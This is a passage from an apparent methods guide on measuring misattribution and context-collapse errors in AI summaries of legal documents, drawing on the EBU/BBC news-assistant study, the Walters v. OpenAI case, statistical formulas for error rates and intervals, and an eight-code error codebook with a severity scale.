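To find omissions, the researcher needs a lawyer to read the document before seeing any summary and list the points that a summary of a given length should include. For Harrow, the list might include that the suit was revived, that no court had yet heard evidence, and that there was a dissent. Raters then check the summary for each point and count the omissions. The count depends on the lawyer's list, and another lawyer might have added the Authority's safety argument. The list also does little to detect misleading emphasis. A summary could include all three points and still devote most of its length to the dissent, and someone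 would have to judge whether that misleads.

### Broadcasters as judges of AI answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was the largest recent study in which publishers judged AI accounts of the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. It covered answers to questions, not summaries of official documents. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its journalism where possible and had its own journalists rate the answers, so the study resembles the source-verified surveys.

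Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", came from real searches. Finland's Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, making 23 sets of 120 answers, for a possible 2,760. After refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to rate, 2,709 core responses remained. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, both long since superseded. Copilot and Perplexity used default models that the report does not identify.

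The 271 journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had produced it. They rated its accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotations), its sourcing, its separation of opinion from fact, any editorializing attributed to their own organization, and its context. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. The journalists had to describe in writing any problem they rated as significant, and to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

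Project teams at each broadcaster then checked whether every significant issue was supported by clear evidence and correctly classified. They compared similar cases and consulted the journalist or the central team where ratings seemed inconsistent. The central team checked the quality of the data again when it arrived, but each broadcaster remained responsible for its own ratings.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate was about 34%.

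The sourcing and context figures both include problems beyond the errors defined in this reference. "Sourcing" covered false attributions, but also answers with no source and links to pages that did not support the claim. "Context" meant whether a non-expert had enough information to understand the answer, so it included plain omission as well as context collapse.

The BBC published a smaller study of the same four assistants in February 2025. It found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers, and DW, the German broadcaster, reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. In the second round, the rate for the BBC's 237 answers was 37%. The drop may not mean the assistants improved, because the broadcasters had to set the questions further in advance the second time, which made fast-moving stories, which assistants struggle with, less likely. However,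 the second round used only free versions, while the first had used paid versions of some assistants, and this change could have raised the rate.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to have followed. It was still citing the 45% and 31% figures at a UN event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

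### The broadcasters' stake

The broadcasters had reasons to want a high error rate, because it supports the demands that BBC and EBU executives make in the foreword to the EBU's report. The executives argue that AI answers may be drawing readers away from publishers, and that publishers lose trust when an assistant garbles their work. They ask for more control over how AI companies use their content, for prominent links to it, and for regulators to consider action.

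Raters had to support their ratings with evidence, and other people checked the ratings. The organizers also took some care to make the test fair to the assistants. They chose questions by how many broadcasters had published relevant material, not by difficulty, and they did not penalize an assistant for using other publishers' work. Broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

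Hiding the assistants' names makes it unlikely that a grudge against Google explains Gemini's poor score. It can't correct for journalists being harsh on AI in general, because they had no human-written answers to rate for comparison. The people who checked the ratings mostly worked for the same broadcasters. They also concentrated on issues already rated as significant, so they were better placed to remove false alarms than to find errors that a journalist had missed.

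The type of complaint matters here too, as it did in San Jose. According to one ChatGPT answer, police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited put the start of the new investigation during his appeal. Anyone can confirm that error by reading the article. In another answer, ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience". Spain's RTVE objected that its source suggested a lack of "preparation", and called the difference "a very relevant nuance". RTVE may be right, but an outsider could reasonably disagree, and the San Jose reporters almost certainly would have.

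The journalists seem to have found some criteria harder to judge than others. They answered "don't know" for 1.5% of responses when judging accuracy and for 4.5% when judging whether the response separated opinion from fact.

The study had no counterpart to Tillinghast's second questionnaire. A researcher could ask a language model to defend its sentence, but the response would be a new argument, not a recollection of the original intent behind the sentence. For AI summaries, the second opinion has to come from someone with no interest in the outcome. If outside raters had judged a random sample of the same answers again, readers would know how much of the 45% depended on who was judging. Until someone does that, the figure is best read as the rate at which publishers found serious fault with AI answers in mid-2025. Dismissing it as lobbying would be unreasonable, since a missing source or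 a wrong date is easy to verify.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is a rater with less at stake. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the responses by hand. Full Fact publishes its benchmark answers, so a reader who doubts a mark can inspect the standard behind it. On questions where the rules differ among the UK's four nations, several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the country as if it applied everywhere. In a summary of a statute, that would be context collapse. But Full Fact was judging whether the answers were correct and useful to the public, not whether they agreed with a particular document.

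### A rule for choosing

Summaries of legal and official documents should be judged against the text first. Two raters compare each claim with the stored version of the document, and if both find that the wording plainly supports or contradicts the claim, their verdict stands. The document's author can't overrule it by explaining what the document was meant to say, because readers don't have that explanation.

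The researcher consults the author only where the meaning remains in dispute. An agency, for example, can say whether "eligible applicants" in its report included people who had already been refused. The researcher should ask about the passage before showing the author the summary, since an author who has seen an unflattering summary may start defending the document. The questions should also cover only the author's own statements. A committee's staff can explain its recommendation but have no special authority on what a hostile witness meant. Judges will seldom answer such questions, so the researcher usually has to proceed without their answers.

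An independent lawyer makes the final decision. The lawyer should have no connection with the parties, the author or the company that built the model, and should not know whether a person or a model wrote the summary. The lawyer reads the passage, the surrounding text and any reply from the author, then gives a verdict with a written reason. The author's explanation counts only as far as the document's wording allows. Lawyers sometimes disagree about what a court held, so "unresolved" must be a possible verdict. The same lawyer can judge complaints about emphasis, preferably by reading the whole summary against the whole document.

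Suppose a study contains 400 claims. The raters, working from the text alone, agree that 350 are right and 20 are wrong, and disagree about the other 30. After hearing from the authors who reply, the lawyer finds 9 of the 30 wrong and 17 right, and leaves 4 unresolved. The error rate is 29 out of 400, or 7.3%, if the unresolved claims count as right, and 33 out of 400, or 8.3%, if they count as wrong. The researcher should publish both figures, along with the number of claims decided at each stage. If the authors had objected to 24 of the 30 disputed claims and the researcher had counted each objection as an error, the rate would have been 44 out of 400, or 11%.

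## Sampling documents and summaries, and calculating error rates

An error rate such as the 7.3% in the example of 400 claims depends on which documents the claims came from. Rates varied widely by question in the EBU study of news answers. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing problems in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Similarly, a study of easy rulings would find a low error rate for almost any model.

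### Choosing the documents

The researcher starts with a list of every document the study should represent, such as all the opinions an appeals court published in one year, and draws from it at random. This may yield too few of the documents where misattribution is most likely. For example, if one ruling in ten has a dissent, a sample of 60 rulings will include about six with dissents. The researcher can instead divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw a set number from each.

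The useful ways to divide legal and official documents are by type, length, number of speakers and date. In a long document, a passage may be many pages from the heading that identifies its speaker. A unanimous ruling has no dissent to confuse with the majority opinion, but it still describes the parties' arguments.

Drawing extra documents from one group distorts the overall error rate unless the researcher corrects for it. Suppose half of the sampled rulings have a dissent, but only 10% of the court's rulings do. If 12% of claims are wrong in summaries of rulings with a dissent and 4% are wrong in the others, the error rate for the sample is 8%. The estimate for the court as a whole is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.8%.

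Some of the documents should be newer than the model's training data. That data probably includes famous older rulings and articles about them, so the model may summarize such a ruling partly from memory. It can't have memorized a newer document, but it may still guess well about the contents. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news to six chatbots whose training data ended before then. When the researchers switched off web search, the models they retested still chose the right answer 51 to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options.

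A model given only the name of a case might still write several correct sentences about it. As a control, the researcher can give the model only the case name, court and date, ask for a summary, and see which claims it gets right without the text.

### Confirming that the system read the document

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT about a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT produced an account in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The case had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court (*Walters v. OpenAI*).

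AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a think-tank article, quotes the court's order of 19 May 2025 on what Riehl had given ChatGPT. Riehl "pasted sections of the Ferguson complaint into ChatGPT" and received an accurate summary of those sections. He then supplied only a web link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, but after he tried the same link twice more, it produced the false accusation.

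OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which draws on the chat logs, says that Riehl closed the first chat and opened a new one before he pasted the link. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, so all it had from the complaint in the new chat was a web address. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact after so many warnings.

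A tester who noted only that ChatGPT had summarized the complaint twice would have recorded one accurate summary and one grave misattribution. But the model did not have the text of the complaint in the second chat, so the error was not a misreading. Such cases should be counted separately. Suppose a system writes 200 summaries, fails to open the document in 20 cases and gets all 20 wrong, and makes errors in 18 of the other 180. The error rate is 19% (38 of 200) for someone who relies on the summaries, but 10% (18 of 180) for the documents that the system opened. The researcher should publish both rates.

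Many current chatbots can open links, which makes the failure harder to spot. A system that can't reach a ruling may find a news report about it and summarize that instead. In 32.7% of the wrong answers that Suzgun and colleagues analyzed, the model had used a different source on the same topic, with different details. In another 38.8%, it had found too little relevant material or none. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives an example of a model using a different source. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the model found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12%, and answered 10%.

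Links in an answer are weak evidence that the system used the right page. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers in the February test but ranked fifth of six in accuracy.

Pasting the whole document into the prompt is the simplest safeguard, provided it fits within the model's input limit. Uploading a file is less reliable because some systems retrieve only selected passages from it. After the summary is finished, the tester can ask in the same chat for the document's last sentence, or for a detail from the middle that no news report would mention. Asking earlier could influence the summary. In tests with web search, the tester should also save the address of every page the system shows that it opened.

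### Settings to fix and settings to vary

Pasting a document into the prompt tests how well a model summarizes text it has been given. Testing with web search is closer to what many users experience, but the result also depends on whether the system finds the document. If a study mixes the two methods, researchers can't tell whether an error came from the search or the summarizing.

The prompt should be the same for every document and contain no assumptions about the document's contents. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small false detail to questions about US and Canadian news, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. A request to "summarize why the court found that the Authority knew of the hazard" would introduce a similar error in the Harrow case.

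The researcher should also set a word limit, since a longer summary has room for more errors but also for more of the conditions that a short one omits. To study context collapse, the researcher can request 100-word and 300-word summaries of the same rulings and check whether the longer ones include conditions missing from the shorter ones.

A product's name does not identify the model behind it. ChatGPT's free tier switched from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 after the broadcasters had collected answers but before the EBU published the results.

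*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit of 17 chatbots in scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts, reports its test setup in the detail that a reader needs. The testers used no system prompt (hidden instructions to the model), a temperature of 1.0 (which controls randomness in word choice) and a limit of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply. For five of the chatbots, they tested two consecutive versions with the same procedure. Consumer apps usually have a system prompt, so the same model may behave differently there.

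Because of the randomness, one prompt can produce different summaries on different runs. According to OpenAI, Riehl and Walters later tried to recreate the false accusation, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT ever repeated it. Each run should start in a new chat, and the tester should keep every output. An error that occurs in 5% of runs on a given document has a 14% chance of appearing at least once in three runs and a 40% chance in ten. Repeated runs show how stable a model is, but a new document usually adds more information about its average error rate than another summary of an old one.

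### How the form of the test changes the rate

In the February test, six chatbots answered questions about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation, choosing from five possible answers each time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

Suzgun and colleagues then tested how much the multiple-choice options had helped the chatbots by asking the questions from a single day, 6 April 2026, with and without them. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three AI graders marked the free responses. The share of wrong answers therefore more than doubled, from 13% to about 29%. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The chatbots' ranking did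 not change, so the multiple-choice scores were more reliable for comparing the chatbots than for estimating how often each would be wrong.

A summary is an even freer format, because the model chooses which statements to make and can leave out whatever is difficult. Accuracy on questions about a ruling therefore doesn't show how accurate summaries of it are. Of the 1,497 wrong answers in the February test, 67 attributed a fact to the wrong person, organization or place, and 23 dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as by confusing "proposed" with "enacted". Together these are only 0.7% of the 12,600 answers. But a model that picks one of five options has little opportunity to drop a condition, so this figure is almost no help in estimating how often context collapse occurs in summaries.

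### Choosing what to divide by

The choice of denominator can change an error rate as much as the test format does. Of the 2,709 answers that the broadcasters' journalists rated, 1,053 contained direct quotations, and 128 of those had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. That is 12.2% of the answers with quotations, but 4.7% of all answers. The 12.2% rate is the one that matters to someone looking at a quotation in an answer, while 4.7% is the chance that any given answer contains a seriously inaccurate quotation. Another 291 answers had minor problems with quotations, and including them raises the 12.2% rate to 39.8% (419 of 1,053).

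The table breaks down the significant problems by assistant. The last column shows the margin of uncertainty around the rate for answers with quotations.

| Assistant | All answers | Answers with quotations | Significant problems | Share of all answers | Share of answers with quotations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 675 | 190 | 8 | 1.2% | 4.2% | 2.1–8.1% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 262 | 28 | 4.1% | 10.7% | 7.5–15.0% |
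| Perplexity | 681 | 311 | 33 | 4.8% | 10.6% | 7.7–14.5% |
| Gemini | 675 | 290 | 59 | 8.7% | 20.3% | 16.1–25.4% |
| Total | 2,709 | 1,053 | 128 | 4.7% | 12.2% | 10.3–14.3% |

An assistant that rarely quotes has few chances to misquote. Copilot used quotations in 28% of its answers and Perplexity in 46%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did equally well when they quoted, but Perplexity misquoted in a larger share of all its answers because it quoted more often.

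The journalists rated whole answers, so these error rates are per answer, not per quotation. An answer with one bad quotation among four counts the same as an answer whose only quotation is bad. The journalists chose "don't know" for 51 of the answers with quotations, 29 of them from Gemini. Excluding those answers would raise Gemini's rate from 20.3% to 22.6%.

A sensible denominator for the misattribution rate in legal summaries is the number of claims that credit something to a speaker or document. For context collapse, it is the number of claims based on a passage with a condition or a limited status, since only those claims can omit one.

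### Margins of uncertainty

Eight errors in 190 answers is a small count, and another sample might easily have produced five or twelve. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for rare errors. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

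(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Copilot, *p* is 8/190, or 0.0421. The formula becomes (0.0522 ± 0.0303) / 1.0202, which gives 2.1% to 8.1%. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would run from 1.4% to 7.1%. If the sample contained no errors, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the system had been proved perfect.

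Gemini's interval lies entirely above Copilot's, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The intervals for ChatGPT and Perplexity are almost the same. When two systems summarize the same documents, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their intervals. Intervals of this kind don't account for raters who are too harsh or who miss errors.

### How many quotations to check

The same reasoning, run backwards, tells the researcher how large a sample to collect. To estimate a rate of about *p* to within *d* on either side, the researcher needs roughly:

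*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With an expected rate of 12% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.0025, or about 163 quotations. A margin of 2 points requires about 1,015. The expected rate has to come from a pilot or an earlier study. The 12% used here is the broadcasters' rate for whole answers, so a researcher checking single quotations should revise it after the first few dozen.

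The formula assumes that each quotation is a separate piece of evidence. Quotations from one document are not, because a confusing ruling may cause several errors in the same summary. The researcher corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of quotations per document, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within one document are. *ρ* is 0 if quotations from the same document are no more alike than quotations from different ones, and 1 if all the quotations from a document are right or wrong together. With five quotations per document and a *ρ* of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the researcher needs about 294 quotations from 59 documents. With 20 per document and the same *ρ*, the multiplier is 4.8, and the researcher needs about 783 quotations from 40 documents. Raters therefore have far fewer quotations to check if the researcher takes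 a few from each of many documents.

The correction also applies to the broadcasters' data, because all of the answers were to the same 30 questions. If the answers with quotations were spread evenly over the questions and *ρ* were 0.2, Copilot's interval would widen to about 2 to 10% and Gemini's to about 14 to 29%, and the two would still not overlap. The EBU's report doesn't give a value for *ρ*, so these wider intervals only show whether the conclusion would hold under a fairly strong correlation.

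### When no error turns up

If a researcher checks 100 quotations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 100 quotations would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. After *n* checks without an error, the approximate upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is 3/*n*. This limit is 1.8% for 163 quotations and 1% for 300.

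This limit also rises when several results come from the same document. If the 300 quotations included five from each document and *ρ* were 0.2, they would count as only about 167 independent quotations (300 / 1.8), and the limit would rise to 1.8%. The researcher can't estimate *ρ* from a sample without errors, and so has to take it from a pilot or try several plausible values.

### Errors per summary, per claim and per 100 words

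Suppose two models each summarize the same 100 rulings. Model A writes short summaries and Model B writes long ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 100 words | 300 words |
| Claims per summary | 5 | 18 |
| Total errors | 30 | 54 |
| Summaries with an error | 25% | 40% |
| Errors per summary | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Errors per 100 claims | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Errors per 100 words | 0.30 | 0.18 |

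Model B has a higher error rate than Model A per summary, but a lower one per claim and per word. A lawyer who reads one summary of a ruling has a 40% chance of encountering an error with Model B and a 25% chance with Model A, but learns more than three times as much from Model B's summary. Errors per claim are the fairest measure of how accurately a model handles each statement.

The number of errors per claim depends on how finely raters split the text into claims. One rater might treat "the court revived the suit and sent it back for trial" as one claim and another as two, so raters must use the same splitting rules for every system. A model can also lower its rate by adding claims that are hard to get wrong, such as the name of the court. Counting words for a rate per 100 words requires no judgment, but wordy phrasing lowers that rate without making the summary more accurate.

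To compare AI summaries with the newspaper surveys, the researcher needs the number of errors per summary, the share of summaries with at least one error, and the lengths of the summaries and the articles.

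## Writing the error categories and the severity scale

An error rate depends on what the raters count as an error, so the researcher writes a codebook before anyone marks a summary. The codebook lists the error categories (codes) and gives a rule for applying each one. Newsrooms, computer scientists and lawyers have already produced similar lists. None fits summaries of legal documents well, but each has something worth borrowing.

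### Four existing sets of categories

The newspaper surveys divided 14 types of error into mistakes of fact and mistakes of judgment. Tillinghast compares this division to the difference between what a word denotes and what it connotes. A wrong address is an error whether or not anyone confirms it, while overemphasis is an error only if someone who knows the subject confirms it. In one study he cites, a source objected that a reporter had mentioned a new school official's race near the top of the story, as if it mattered more than the official's qualifications.

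The BBC and the EBU published a much longer list alongside their study of news answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) describes 38 "failure modes", most with real examples from the broadcasters' journalists. It sorts them into seven groups: accuracy, direct quotations, context, opinion presented as fact, editorializing, sourcing (14 of the 38), and operational problems such as tone.

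Researchers in language processing started by comparing summaries with their source text. Maynez and colleagues (2020) divided unfaithful content into contradictions of the source and additions to it. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors by the part of the text that went wrong, such as the verb, the people or things involved, the time and place, or the link between two statements. Both teams studied news summaries by models that are now obsolete, but their categories don't depend on the model.

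Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. Its labels include "fabricated", "false quotes" and "misrepresented", combined with the kind of material affected, such as case law or exhibits. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. The database grew by about five cases a day over that period, but this can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain errors that no court noticed.

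The table shows how each set would probably classify two errors in a summary of the *Harrow* ruling.

| Set of categories | Main divisions | Dissent's warning credited to the court | Allegation reported as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper surveys | Mistakes of fact, mistakes of judgment | Misquote or wrong name | Omission |
| BBC and EBU toolkit | 38 failure modes in seven groups | Quotation credited to the wrong speaker | Lack of fidelity to the source |
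| Maynez and colleagues; FRANK | Contradictions and additions; parts of the text | Contradiction; wrong person or thing | Contradiction; wrong verb |
| Charlotin | Fabricated, false quotes, misrepresented | Misrepresented case law | Misrepresented case law |

The newspaper list has no category for a wrong level of legal force. Tillinghast's category of omitted qualifying phrases included complaints from both the San Jose judge and the fire captain. Newspaper coverage had presented the judge's hope as a forecast and left out the captain's limit on which fires he meant. Because the category combines these errors, it doesn't show how often newspapers turn hopes into forecasts.

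The toolkit covers attribution to speakers better than the other three sets do. It has one failure mode for quotations credited to the wrong person and another for misattributed opinions. But it distinguishes the status of statements only as opinion or fact, and a legal summary also has to separate allegations from findings and proposed rules from final ones. Its four failure modes for quotations cover invented, altered, misattributed and unmarked quotations, but not an exact quotation whose surrounding passage gives it a different meaning.

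The language-processing schemes rarely record who a claim is attributed to. FRANK would put a dissent credited to the majority in the same category as a summary that confused two railway stations. Some newer work is more useful for legal texts. Demir and Canbaz, for example, separated speaker errors from condition errors when they planted false claims about New York decisions.

Charlotin's categories suit court filings, where the most conspicuous error is a case that doesn't exist. A model that summarizes a ruling it has been given will rarely invent the ruling, so nearly all of its errors would be labelled "misrepresented". The labels planned by the legal research service Lexis have the same limitation. According to UNC Law Library, they are a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding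 attributed to a real case. The last label would cover both a party's argument presented as the court's holding and a real holding without its conditions.

### A working codebook

The codebook below has eight codes. To illustrate all of them, suppose the *Harrow* majority also wrote that an authority with notice of a hazard is liable "only if it had time to make repairs".

| Code | Definition | Example of the error |
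|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Credits a statement, finding or act to a person, body or document that did not make it | "The court considered the platform safe." (The Authority argued this.) |
| Wrong status | Gives a statement more or less legal force than it has in the document | "The court found a hazard on the platform." (It assumed one because Harrow alleged it.) |
| Altered quotation | Changes the words inside quotation marks | A dissenting judge wrote that the ruling "will bankrupt the transit system". |
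| Quotation against its passage | Quotes exact words to which the surrounding passage gives a different meaning | The court wrote that the Authority "had notice". (The ruling has "may have had notice".) |
| Lost condition | Drops or changes a limit on when, where or to whom a statement applies | "An authority with notice of a hazard is liable." |
| Lost date or later history | Presents as current something that the document dates or describes as changed | "A court has dismissed Harrow's suit." |
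| Unsupported claim | Adds something that the document neither states nor implies | "The court ordered the Authority to repair the platform." |
| Material omission | Leaves out an important point without making any remaining claim wrong | The summary never mentions that the appeals court revived the suit. |

Wrong speaker is misattribution. Wrong status, quotation against its passage, lost condition, and lost date or later history are forms of context collapse. Raters will also find errors of neither kind, which they record under the other three codes.

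Raters can classify the easy cases from the definitions, but they also need rules for the borderline ones. The examples in the toolkit are a good source of these rules.

Many disputes about who said something arise because one body has repeated another's statement. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with the claim that climate change had increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but ZDF had only reported the claim, which Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, had made. Courts likewise retell parties' arguments, so the rater codes "the court said" as wrong speaker for such an argument unless the court adopts it, for instance by writing "we agree".

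Vague descriptions of speakers also need a rule. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance, which Yezza and colleagues class as misleading attribution. "A judge warned" is similarly vague when the judge dissented. The rater codes it as wrong status, not wrong speaker, because the description is true but a reader can't tell from it that the warning has no force as law.

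Calling a final rule a proposal is a wrong-status error, and so is calling a proposal a final rule. A neutral verb is acceptable if the reader can see what kind of document the statement comes from. "The complaint says the platform was hazardous" passes because a complaint consists of allegations. Copilot broke this rule when it presented the White House's explanation of how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

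Raters will sometimes hesitate between wrong status and lost condition, because both can result from a dropped phrase. They should choose based on what the missing words did. "Alleged" and "proposed" show how much force a statement has, so dropping them is a wrong-status error. "Only if it had time to make repairs" limits when a rule applies, so dropping it is a lost-condition error.

Raters ignore differences in typography and a changed capital at the start of a quotation. They code any other unmarked change as an altered quotation, however small, and can give it a low severity score if it matters little. For example, Perplexity gave a quotation in which EU membership criteria "remain unmet", but the European Parliament had written that they "are not up for negotiation". This is an altered quotation because the original sentence is identifiable. If raters can't find a sentence that the model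 could have been quoting, they code the quotation as an unsupported claim. If a quotation stops just before a "not" or starts just after a "may", they code it as a quotation against its passage.

Omitting a condition can make a rule look narrower as well as broader. One of the San Jose stories said a quarantine prohibited moving elm plants into an area. The tree specialist cited in the story objected that the quarantine also prohibited moving them within the area and out of it. The reporter called the objection "semantics", but the story had omitted two of the three prohibitions.

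A summary can also leave out the conditions on a number. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. Its numbers were correct, but according to the source it cited, only 29 of those events had enough data to judge. The share was therefore 25 out of 29, or 86%, not the 11% the answer implied.

A summary can repeat its source accurately and still be outdated. Copilot used a 2023 news story to say that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, which was no longer true in 2025. The rater codes this as a lost date because the story was dated and the answer presented its contents as current. "In 2023, Sweden had not yet joined" would have been faithful.

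Later history counts only if it appears in the record the researcher chose in advance. If a higher court reverses the *Harrow* ruling next year, a summary written today does not become unfaithful. The researcher can note in a separate column that the summary is out of date, which matters to readers but is not an error in summarizing the document.

Raters use the code "unsupported claim" only when a claim is wrong in a way that no other code describes. They also mark the claim as "contradicted" or "absent", following the division that Maynez and colleagues introduced. For example, Perplexity told Czech Radio that the Czech Republic had banned surrogacy completely, but Czech law neither prohibits nor permits it. If a source document included this fact, the rater would code the claim as unsupported and contradicted.

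Raters judge omissions against the list of essential points that a lawyer drew up before seeing any summaries. They code omissions once for the whole summary, so the researcher reports them per summary and excludes them from the per-claim error rate.

### Coding the Harrow summary

The summary was one sentence: "The court ruled that the Authority knew of the hazard and warned that the decision 'will bankrupt every transit system'." Suppose the lawyer's list for *Harrow* has three points: the appeals court revived the suit, no court had yet heard evidence, and one judge dissented. The coding would look like this:

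| Part of the summary | What the ruling contains | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The court ruled that the Authority knew": presented as settled | The majority wrote "on the facts alleged" and "may" | Wrong status | None |
| "The court ruled that the Authority knew": the word "knew" | The majority wrote "had notice" | Unsupported claim (contradicted), if the lawyer confirms it | None |
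| "warned that the decision 'will bankrupt every transit system'" | One judge wrote this in dissent | Wrong speaker | Wrong status |
| Whole summary | The appeals court revived the suit | Material omission | None |

The claim about the warning receives two codes, one for the speaker and one for the status, because the summary attributes a dissenting judge's prediction to the court. To decide how many errors a claim contains, the rater imagines correcting them one at a time. Changing "the court warned" to "a dissenting judge warned" fixes both the speaker and the status, so this is one error with two codes. The main code is the one whose correction also fixes the other problem. Here it is wrong speaker, because correcting only the status, by adding "in a remark without legal force", would not tell the reader who was speaking.

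The claim about knowledge contains two errors if the lawyer considers "known" different from "had notice". When a rater restores the status, the claim becomes "on the facts alleged, the Authority may have known of the hazard", which still needs a second correction to replace "known" with "had notice".

The same reasoning limits how many omissions the rater counts. The summary leaves out all three points on the lawyer's list, but the rater has already counted two of them under other errors. Leaving out that no court had heard evidence helped make an assumption look like a finding, and leaving out the dissent is part of the wrong-speaker error. The rater therefore counts only one separate omission, the failure to mention that the suit was revived.

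The one-sentence summary therefore has two claims, both wrong. The claims contain three errors, which have four codes in total, and the summary also has one omission. A study should report the numbers of wrong claims and errors separately, and use only main codes in any table whose rows add up to a total.

Counting codes instead of wrong claims can inflate the error rate. In the earlier example of 400 claims, 29 were wrong, counting the unresolved ones as right. Suppose each of the 29 contains one error and 9 of those errors have a second code. The codes would total 38, and someone who mistook that for the number of wrong claims would report an error rate of 9.5% instead of 7.3%. Second codes are still worth keeping because they show how often naming the wrong speaker also changes a statement's force.

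The *Mata* entry in Charlotin's database seems to follow a similar rule. The lawyers' invented cases included invented quotations, but the entry counts only one false quotation. Charlotin probably treated a quotation from a nonexistent case as part of the fabricated case.

### Scoring severity

A misspelled name and an omitted deadline each count as one error, so the rater also scores how much each one matters. Maier's survey used a scale from 1 to 7, while the broadcasters' journalists looked for problems that "could materially mislead the user", in the toolkit's words.

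A seven-point scale allows fine distinctions, but one source may give a 3 to an error that another would give a 5. People who appear in a story may also rate an error by how much it embarrassed them, which has little to do with its effect on readers. The broadcasters' test focuses on readers and produces an easily understood figure, the share of answers with a significant problem. However, it can't distinguish an error that leaves someone slightly confused about a trade dispute from one that leads someone to take the wrong medicine. "Materially mislead" also doesn't specify who the reader is or what they want to do.

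For legal and official documents, it is more useful to ask whether the error would make a reader act differently. The researcher chooses the reader and the task before coding begins. For *Harrow*, the reader could be a lawyer who represents another injured passenger and is deciding whether and how to use the ruling. Raters assume this reader sees the whole summary but does not open the source document.

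| Score | Would the reader act differently? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, and the reader's understanding is sound | The summary misspells the dissenting judge's name |
| 2 | No, but the reader would believe something false about a point of substance | The summary credits the Authority's safety argument to its insurer |
| 3 | Yes, with consequences that the reader could put right | The lawyer drafts an argument around a finding that the court never made |
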